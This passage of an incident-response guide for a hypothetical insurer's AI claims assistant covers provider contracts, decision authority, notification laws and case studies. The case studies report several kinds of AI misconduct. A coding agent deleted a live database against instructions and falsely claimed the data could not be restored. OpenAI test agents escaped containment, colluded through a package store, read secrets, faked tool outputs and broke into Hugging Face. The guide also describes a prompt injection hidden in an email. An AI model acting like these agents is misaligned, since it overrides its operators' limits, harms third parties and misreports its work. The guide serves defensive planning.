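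This is a sensible split of everyday work, but it assigns detection to the deployer even though the provider may see an attack first. The contract should therefore require each side to warn the other. NIST advises customers to define information flows, coordination and the provider's authority to act on their behalf. A contract should also limit provider actions such as sharing cleaned-up incident details with other customers or deactivating a service without asking. The same advice applies if the insurer hires an outside SOC, because without such terms its analysts would have no clear right to suspend the assistant.

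The insurer might seek these terms from its model provider:

| Subject | Term to seek | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A list of what the provider keeps and for how long, and a duty to preserve it on request | Stops routine deletion while staff investigate |
| Emergency contact | A desk that answers day and night, which both sides test twice a year | Avoids the ordinary support queue at 02:14 |
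| Authority | A list of actions the provider may take alone, with immediate notice | Lets staff tell a provider's block from an attack |
| Warnings | Prompt notice of attacks on other customers that could affect the insurer | Gives the SOC something specific to look for |
| Model changes | A fixed version, advance notice and a period when both versions run | Allows testing before a switch |
| Retired models | Temporary access to the old version for investigations | Lets staff rerun the incident on the right model |

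A mid-sized insurer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can still note what is missing from them and prepare for the gaps. It has to keep complete copies of the logs itself if the provider makes no promise about them, and its staff must be able to revoke the provider's key on their own if there is no emergency contact.

Official guidance on this relationship is unfinished. NIST's November 2026 bulletin lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible projects. Incident response playbooks suited to AI supply chains came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Several of the team work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. It is still useful for an insurer to agree a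 phone number with its provider.

### When the provider changes or withdraws a model

A provider can change a model without the deployer doing anything. Iyer cites a study that measured how the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023, with no transparency from OpenAI about the updates. A deployer that waits for a notice may miss such a change. Iyer recommends using software to detect changes and giving a named person the authority to freeze the system when the software finds one.

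The insurer can use the replays it has already run to build a simple detector for changes in the assistant's behaviour. In its test before the restart, the attacker's email led the assistant to request another customer's record in 34 of 299 runs, or about 11%. Staff could rerun the same email 100 times each night. If the count jumped from about 11 to 25, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the model owner should find out what had changed. Staff should run other test emails too, because a new version may behave differently only on those.

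If the provider updates the model during recovery, after staff have checked 2,000 of the 2,995 drafts, the insurer's evidence from those drafts applies to a version that no longer runs, so staff should restart the count. The database permission still protects other customers' records.

The model owner should decide whether to accept a planned new version, after the SOC has repeated its attack tests. But the owner cannot veto a withdrawal, so if the provider suddenly disables a model because of a dangerous flaw, the insurer can only choose what to do next. A different model connected immediately will not have passed any of the insurer's tests, so it should start at the drafting stage, with staff sending every reply. If no substitute is ready, staff answer claims themselves and send urgent cases to the telephone line.

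### The insurer's decision table

Under the rules below, the analyst could have kept the assistant suspended until 04:14 without anyone's permission, but would have had to call the model owner and the commander immediately. The owner could have explained the storm, and the analyst could have moved to a mail hold after checking for leaks. At a smaller company, one person may fill several roles, as long as the commander is not also the model owner.

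| Decision | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who else is involved | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing mail | Security tool or SOC analyst | Security tool | Claims staff read and release the mail | Mail stays on hold |
| Suspend the assistant for up to two hours | Security tool with two independent signals, or SOC analyst | Security tool | Analyst calls the model owner and commander at once | Suspension becomes a mail hold |
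| Extend the suspension | Commander and model owner; commander alone if staff have confirmed an attack | SOC analyst | Claims manager arranges cover | Deputies decide; otherwise a mail hold |
| Reset memory, change permissions or roll back | Model owner, after the commander confirms that staff have copied the evidence | AI engineer | SOC checks the result | No change; mail stays on hold |
| Restart the assistant or move it to the next stage | Commander and model owner together | AI engineer | Chief operating officer settles disagreements | Assistant stays at its present stage |
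| Ask the provider to preserve logs or block a key | Commander | SOC analyst, through the emergency contact | Model owner | Insurer revokes the key and relies on its own logs |
| Accept a new model version | Model owner | AI engineer | SOC repeats the attack tests | Old version stays; if it is gone, staff answer claims |
| Switch off an AI defence | Commander | SOC analyst | Risk department reviews the decision | Deputy commander decides |
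| Judge whether an automated action was correct | Internal audit | Internal audit | SOC and model owner give evidence | Verdict stays "unknown", with a review date |

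## Who outside the organisation must be told, and when?

The invented insurer's decision table lists who may stop and restart the claims assistant, but not who informs people outside the company. By 07:45, when the model owner finds the hidden instruction, the insurer may have to report the incident to a regulator. Another insurer may receive an email from the same attacker tonight, and a customer does not yet know that a stranger has their policy record.

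The insurer needs separate channels for incident reporting, information sharing and contact with affected parties. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a set period after an incident. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments that helps all of them prevent incidents. Contact with affected parties is part of the response and happens in real time. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less.

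### Legal deadlines for ordinary companies

Most notification laws do not ask whether an AI system was involved. They ask what happened to data or to a service, so an AI incident has to fit categories that legislators wrote with other things in mind. The main rules in early December 2026 are:

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours to the authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
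| NIS2, the EU's security directive for important sectors | Mostly medium and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware; two later reports |
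| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' personal information | Usually discovery of the breach | Varies; 30 days to tell residents in California and New York |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Many organisations in 16 sectors | Reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom; not yet in force |

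The GDPR's reporting period starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. At 02:20 the insurer's analyst had only a suspicion. At 07:45 the model owner had the instruction and the reply that contained the record, so the report is due by 07:45 three days later. A regulator might argue that the insurer could have found the leak sooner, since the evidence was already in the logs. Counting from 02:20 would be safer, and would bring the deadline forward by less than six hours.

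In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. The insurer should plan for 72 hours unless the change has become law.

If the model's provider handles personal data on the insurer's behalf and suffers a breach, the GDPR requires the provider to tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer's 72-hour period generally starts when it receives that notice, which is another reason to agree an emergency contact in the contract.

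None of these deadlines leaves time to explain why a model misbehaved, which can take weeks. According to the workshop slides, a common mistake in designing reporting rules is to set timelines too short for thorough analysis. The EU rules partly solve this by letting organisations submit information in stages. The insurer's first notice could be as short as "At 02:09 our claims assistant emailed one customer's policy record to an unauthorised recipient. We have suspended the assistant and are investigating who planted the instruction." The insurer should not blame the model, the provider or the claimant until the evidence supports that.

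### The unfinished US rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but most of its duties depend on a rule that CISA has yet to finish. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still pending. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

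A security executive interviewed in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) put the number of affected companies at about 316,000. The 2024 proposal covers any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones such as certain hospitals. A large insurer would probably qualify because financial services is one of the sectors. But many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, and the final text is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

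The proposal would also require organisations to keep logs, messages and technical evidence about a reported incident for two years. An insurer that deletes its prompt logs after six months would therefore need a way to stop the deletion as soon as it files a report. In return, Poireault explains, the law keeps the report itself, but not the underlying facts, out of public-records requests and enforcement cases.

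Rules nearing completion would give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches of certain sensitive government information, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is unusual because it covers serious harm from an AI system even if there was no attacker and no data leaked. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

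The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

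Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments that delayed the high-risk requirements until at least December 2027 also delayed the rules that define a high-risk system. So on the most natural reading, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet.

Even after the delay, the insurer's assistant would probably fall outside it. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but it does not list answering claims correspondence. If the assistant invents an exclusion and refuses a valid claim, probably none of the deadlines above will start. The insurer still has to correct the mistake with the claimant, and insurance or consumer law may impose other duties.

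### Rules for frontier developers

Three US states have written incident laws specifically for AI, but only for companies that develop the most powerful models. An insurer that buys access to a model falls outside all three, as do nearly all companies that use AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect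 at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that escapes from a test and copies files from a company's server might meet neither condition, so the developer might not have to report it under the law.

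Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have a parallel duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Sharing with other defenders

Reports to regulators rarely reach an attacker's next target in time to help. CISA's JCDC *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is meant to fill this gap. It asks partners to share information "early and often", because the causes of security problems in AI systems are hard to identify. Its checklists cover what happened, how it was detected, which AI systems it affected, technical traces of the attack, the impact and the steps taken so far.

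This sharing is voluntary and does not fulfil a legal duty to report. The playbook also excludes questions of AI fairness and ethics, so a chatbot that treats some claimants unfairly is not a case for the JCDC.

The insurer could share details of the attack without exposing its customer. Another company would benefit from knowing that the attacker hid white text in a repair estimate, asked for a record by its policy number and got the assistant to save a false permission. It would not need the policy number or the customer's name. Senders can also mark material under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely it may be shared, ranging from named recipients to the general public.

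Lawyers may still hesitate because the legal protections for US companies that share threat data are temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides them, but its current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have asked Congress for another ten years. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that they cite attacks involving AI as a reason for urgency. If the law lapses, the insurer can still share, but its lawyers should review the message first. A separate programme for critical-infrastructure information can also shield voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure.

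Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, exchange information about model vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. A deployer would normally depend on its provider to pass on anything relevant.

### Customers and suppliers during an outage

People who need a service want to know when it will return, whatever stopped it. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and agencies in other countries published guidance for service providers on communicating during outages. Hale (2026), in *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues*, notes that the guidance covers human error and equipment failure as well as attacks, so it applies to outages that a security tool causes by mistake. The guidance recommends clear, timely messages that suit each audience without compromising containment or a police investigation. The Canadian Centre for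 Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) adds that good communication helps a provider keep its credibility.

At 02:30 the insurer could tell claimants that automatic replies have stopped, that it has received their emails, and that anyone without a safe place to stay should ring the emergency number. It should not announce an attack, because it does not yet know of one. It also should not promise that no data has leaked, because that would have been false on the night of the storm.

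The provider needs a different message, with the time, the account, the model version and a request to preserve logs. Sending the provider the customer's full record would spread the leak further.

### When another company's agent causes the harm

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers agents that exceed their limits. Its final stage, Report, has three practices: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" (practices 8 to 10). They extend these three kinds of reporting to incidents that may involve no attacker and that existing laws may not cover. All ten practices are voluntary.

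On 3 December 2026 Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the incident response company Mitiga, criticised the NIST document for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The title of Parnes (2026), *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, raises a fair question, because the company whose server an agent breaks into may have no connection with the agent's operator.

The document makes coordination with such companies part of the operator's response (practice 8). Operators should also create a channel for affected third parties to report incidents (practice 2.3), so a victim that suspects a particular developer's agent should have a way to report it.

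However, both measures depend on the operator. The operator cannot coordinate with a victim until it knows its agent has escaped, and a voluntary practice gives the victim no right to a warning. Services Australia did not hear for 12 weeks that an OpenAI agent had reached its non-public files. The criticism is right that the practices guide the company running the agent. A victim also needs to know how to recognise an agent in its logs, what to ask the operator for and when its own legal duties begin.

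Part of this is ordinary incident response. If an agent opened the insurer's policy records, the insurer would contain the intrusion, and its GDPR notification deadline would run from when it became aware of the breach, even if the developer had known for weeks. The insurer would have one advantage over the victim of a human intruder, because the developer may hold a complete transcript of what the agent did. The insurer should ask for that transcript and a list of every file the agent copied. It should also ask the developer to delete the copies once both sides have secured the evidence, and to confirm the deletion in writing.

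### One leaked record and one false alarm

Suppose the invented insurer has regulated businesses and customers in the EU and the US, and that the night could go one of two ways. In the first version, an injected email leaks one customer's record, including medical details, and the insurer contains the incident with little disruption. In the second, there is no attack, but the security tool misclassifies storm claims as one and stops the claims service for six hours.

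DORA treats an incident as major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss or passes at least two of several thresholds. These thresholds include more than two hours of downtime, effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service, and costs above €100,000.

| Whom to tell | One record leaks | A false alarm stops claims for six hours |
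|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | Yes, within 72 hours | Probably not, since staff can still open the records |
| EU financial regulator, under DORA | Arguably | Probably, if claims handling is a critical service |
| The people affected | The customer, without undue delay | Waiting claimants, as soon as possible |
| US state authorities | New York's, even for one resident; California's only above 500 residents | Probably not |
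| CISA, once CIRCIA is in force | Unlikely for one record | No, because the tool acted with the insurer's authority |
| Other defenders | The attack technique, voluntarily | Little to share |
| Suppliers | The model's provider | The security tool's vendor |

The word "arguably" is needed because older rules did not anticipate this kind of access. The attacker never logged in, and the assistant opened the record with an account that had permission to open it. A cautious lawyer would still call this unauthorised access, because the attacker had no right to see the data. The insurer should settle its position before an incident, because four hours leaves little time to argue about it. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer writing in *Thought for the week*, observes that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents.

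The false alarm can have the shorter reporting deadline. Its downtime passes two hours at 04:14, and if more than 10% of the service's clients are waiting, the insurer has reached two thresholds. If it classifies the outage as major at 05:00, its first report is due by 09:00, whereas it would have three days to report the leak under the GDPR. A security team that closes the alert as a false positive may miss a legal deadline.

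The choice of containment also affects what must be reported. If the insurer had used a mail hold and released the replies promptly, it might have had no outage to report.

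## What do real incidents and exercises show about these plans?

So far, the hypothetical insurer's plan has been applied only to an invented incident. Real incidents are harder to learn from, because organisations rarely publish who noticed a problem, who decided what to do and how long it took. Of the five cases below, from 2025 and 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is by far the best documented.

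### Three cases from 2025

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no sign that anybody had used the flaw against customers. Customers did not hear of the flaw until June, so they had no part in decisions about the response. Until the fix, their main protection was whatever limits they had already set on the documents Copilot could read.

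In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Lemkin discovered the deletion while working with the agent. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

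The deletion would now count as a control incident, since nobody told the agent to delete anything. Lemkin recovered the data only because he didn't believe the agent, so responders should test recovery options themselves. Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, which cannot establish why the agent ran the command.

In the third case, the AI did not malfunction. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent, which businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its tokens gave it access to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Google's threat intelligence team found that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attack affected hundreds of companies. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which ended access through Drift to all customers'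 accounts at once.

The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, heard about the breach on 23 August and later established that the attackers had copied its data between 12 and 17 August. It searched the stolen text for secrets, and found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens. Salesloft initially thought that only Drift's connection to Salesforce was affected, but on 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. An inventory showing which outside AI services held which credentials would have helped these companies, but a playbook for prompt injection would not.

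### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), they prepared using a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had access to engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's wallets.

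The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, at an average of more than $26 million a minute. Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. Its co-chief executive says the company has also replenished 98% of the affected assets (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026).

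To judge the response, an outsider would need to know who first noticed the withdrawals and whether that person had the authority to stop them. At $26 million a minute, spending ten minutes finding a manager with that authority would cost more than $260 million.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. If so, some conventional controls could still have helped. For example, an automatic hold on withdrawals above an hourly limit can work however the thieves got in, provided they cannot change the limit. The AI tool mainly complicates the investigation, because its requests may look like an engineer's ordinary work.

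### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and attacked it without being told to. In the terms that NIST, NSA and CISA introduced that October, this was a control incident, and for Hugging Face it was also a cybersecurity incident.

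OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. Most of the signs involved an internal store of software packages, which agents had started using as a message board to help each other. This timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published about the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
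| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package store had failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new one |
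| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July |
| 17 July | Staff had read Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

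OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is the most instructive because on-call staff had a reasonable, innocent explanation for the alert. A hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, just as a storm produces a surge of email at the insurer. But this explanation did not rule out that the agents had gone outside the test, and they had gained administrator access to the package store the day before.

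Information also wasn't passed on inside the company. The responders who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it or its significance when they dealt with the outage on 5 and 6 July. If those leaders had received the June record, they would have known that the agents were cooperating and that the problem was not only a faulty package store.

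The restart on 7 July is a good reason to check containment before an agent resumes work. OpenAI had closed the route the agents used in June, but they found another and reached an outside website about 47 hours after the new package store came online. The repair removed a vulnerability, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and could still search for a way out.

The delay on 19 July was harmful too. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. Pausing a test for an afternoon loses only some research time, so even a small probability of a serious escape would have justified an automatic stop at 12:03.

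Shutting down the model took longer still. OpenAI reported that the workloads of the main model's family were shut down by 23 July and that its training stopped on 25 July. On 29 July OpenAI shut down one more saved version that it had only just identified, which shows that an organisation needs to know where every copy of a model is before it can shut them all down.

OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Those rights were probably unclear in June. The company's first statement also made its detection of the incident look better than its later report did. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own network that played no part in the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had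 discovered, contained and announced the attack on its systems.

### How Hugging Face responded

The agents compromised Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, credits the company's AI-assisted detection, which uses language models to sort security signals and connect related ones. The company closed the two weaknesses that the agents had used to run their code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It did this without knowing who was responsible or which model powered the attack, so its response is a good example of containment before the cause is known.

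Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. The company reports that the analysis took hours instead of days and that no stolen credentials left its systems.

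Each company had evidence that the other was missing. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation, and OpenAI had files containing Hugging Face's credentials. The companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. They connected their findings only on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

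Some of the agents' records were also unreliable. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% contained false tool outputs, because agents were testing ways to make one command look like another. The fakes were easy to spot, and the reviewers saw no successful change to the original transcripts. But their review covered only 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its response, so they did not independently check OpenAI's timeline of its own decisions.

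### The SANS readiness questions

SANS, the training organisation, has published nine readiness questions based on failures in a July 2026 incident. It does not name the company, but it links to *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The details SANS gives also match Hugging Face's own account, including a weekend attack and the analysis of tens of thousands of commands.

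SANS reports that the severity of the alerts was set too low and that nobody on call received a page. Hugging Face does not say this directly, but one of its fixes was to make sure that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The SANS test is whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The insurer can check this by sending a harmless test alert at that time.

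Hugging Face's experience fully supports another question, whether responders could switch models if their provider refused to analyse the evidence. The insurer could check now whether its usual AI service will analyse an old malicious email. SANS advises most organisations to rent a suitable model and approve the arrangement beforehand, since buying hardware would be excessive. It also advises checking a fallback model for hidden behaviour, which the affected team had not yet done. Some providers also give vetted defenders wider access, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack.

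SANS also asks whether the response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches the organisation's systems. The question is useful, but "vendor" does not quite fit this case, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. A plan that lists only suppliers might have left OpenAI out. The insurer's plan should cover an AI agent from any company, even one it has no contract with.

SANS sells courses on the skills it recommends, and one incident at a technology company is a narrow basis for general advice. SANS says this company rebuilt a third of its systems, which few insurers could do.

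### What organisations report doing after AI incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for patterns across many more cases, using 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents and one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions people took after each incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

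Two people independently labelled 300 of these entries to check the results. The labels they shared made up 66% of all the labels either used, and their two sets were identical for only 27% of entries. After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa), which is good for a judgement this complicated. The model's labels matched each person's slightly more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. But the two people saw only the actions the model had extracted, so this check could not reveal actions the model had missed. In a separate check, another AI model rated 87% of 375 extracted statements as faithful to their articles.

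The most common response was investigating the incident, which appeared in about 33% of the labelled entries. Reporting it came next, at 31%. Depending on the collection, between 34% and 45% of entries included action by courts, police or regulators. Only 20–25% included a restriction on the system or its use, such as switching off a feature. Outright denial or avoidance appeared in 3–4%.

Journalists can see a lawsuit but seldom hear that an engineer has narrowed a permission, so Popchanovska and colleagues' figures do not show that most organisations leave a faulty system running. Some "responses" are only promises, and an incident may appear in more than one collection. The researchers also say they did not test whether any response reduced harm. Their figures do support including lawyers in an exercise, because outside authorities often get involved in the incidents that become public.

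### Government and role-play exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented incident while a facilitator adds new events. In June 2024, CISA's JCDC partnership ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. The exercise lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies, according to CISA. They worked through an attack on an AI-enabled system, focusing on how their organisations would share information and coordinate.

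A second exercise later that year tested a draft of the JCDC's playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The finished playbook came out in January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the exercise scenarios to other organisations.

The exercises clearly influenced that document, but there is little evidence that they affected anyone's performance. A participant from Cisco was convinced afterwards that collaboration, trust and secure information sharing are important, but gave no measurements. OpenAI took part in the first exercise, and two years later its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. The exercise covered coordination between organisations, whereas the mistake of 27 June happened inside one, so the mistake does not prove that the exercise failed.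 It does suggest that a company also needs to rehearse its own decisions to stop and restart.

Brennen's guidebook for In-Q-Tel includes a 60-minute role-play that a single organisation can fit into an ordinary meeting. Participants can discover in that time that two managers each believe they are in charge, but an hour is probably too short to test a long investigation or a handover between shifts.

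### An exercise on a disputed suspension

The invented insurer could practise judging an automated action with the following 90-minute exercise. In the scenario, an AI defence has suspended the claims assistant on a busy weekday, and security staff and the claims department disagree about whether it should have. The participants are an analyst, the incident commander, the model owner, a claims manager, an engineer and a lawyer. The facilitator plays everyone else.

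The facilitator prepares two versions and tosses a coin to choose one. In the first, the assistant was answering genuine questions about renewal letters. In the second, a hidden instruction had also made it disclose two customers' records. Both versions open with the same events, so participants cannot tell from the story alone which version was chosen.

| Minute | Event | What observers record |
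|---|---|---|
| 0 | A medium-severity alert arrives with a fluent explanation from the AI defence: "bulk disclosure, 94% confidence" | Time until somebody responds; whether anyone asks for the raw logs |
| 10 | The claims manager learns that 300 customers are waiting and that renewal letters went out yesterday | Whether the team treats the letters as proof that there was no attack |
| 20 | The model owner orders a restart and the analyst refuses | Who settles it, and how long that takes |
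| 30 | The AI service that staff use to read logs refuses the files | Time until the team has another way to read them |
| 40 | The provider mentions that it will delete its logs tonight | Who asks it to preserve them |
| 55 | An outside company calls to say that it has received a strange email from the assistant | Whether somebody records the call and asks for a copy |
| 70 | The facilitator announces that the outage has passed two hours | Whether anybody raises the reporting deadline |
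| 80 | Each participant writes a verdict on the suspension alone | Agreement with the prepared answer |

The facilitator hands over the most important evidence, a comparison of policy numbers, only if somebody asks for it. The comparison shows no mismatches in the first version of the exercise and two in the second. In the second version, a third record leaks if the team restarts the assistant without removing the planted instruction.

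The final verdict should be based on the four tests of correctness from the insurer's own review. A team can get the overall decision right by luck. With two versions, a team that guesses has a 50% chance of being right once and about a 6% chance of being right four times in a row. The insurer should therefore give more weight at first to how the team reached its decision. The most useful measures are how long it took for one person to take charge, whether staff copied the evidence before changing anything, and whether they checked for leaks before the restart.

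The insurer can test the plan by giving each participant a card before the exercise that asks who may extend a suspension. If only three of the six name the right people, the decision table is not making that authority clear. The insurer can repeat the question a month later with staff who did not take part.

A discussion cannot show whether the technical steps work. After the meeting, an engineer should revoke the credentials of a test copy of the assistant, time how long this takes and confirm that the copy can no longer send email. The team should also run a harder version of the exercise in which a second serious incident begins halfway through, since SANS asks whether organisations have practised handling two in the same week.

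### Surveys, and whether AI-specific plans help

Evidence on how well prepared organisations are comes mostly from companies that sell security products or training. For one of the best-known surveys, the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, IBM paid the Ponemon Institute to survey 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on access to AI. Across the whole sample, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

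The 97% figure describes only about 78 organisations and has no comparison group. If nearly all organisations whose AI was not breached had the same gap, we could learn little from it about who gets breached. The survey covers breaches up to February 2025, before many businesses gave agents access to their email and records. A governance policy is also different from a response plan, and an organisation could have either without the other. The SANS survey of informal AI use that Zeltser cites has the same limitation.

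No published study appears to show that having an AI-specific response plan improves outcomes. The closest evidence concerns incident response in general. In IBM's 2023 report, breaches cost organisations that did a lot of planning and testing $1.49 million less, on average, than those that did little. Organisations that plan and test more may also have more staff and better security, which could explain some of the difference.

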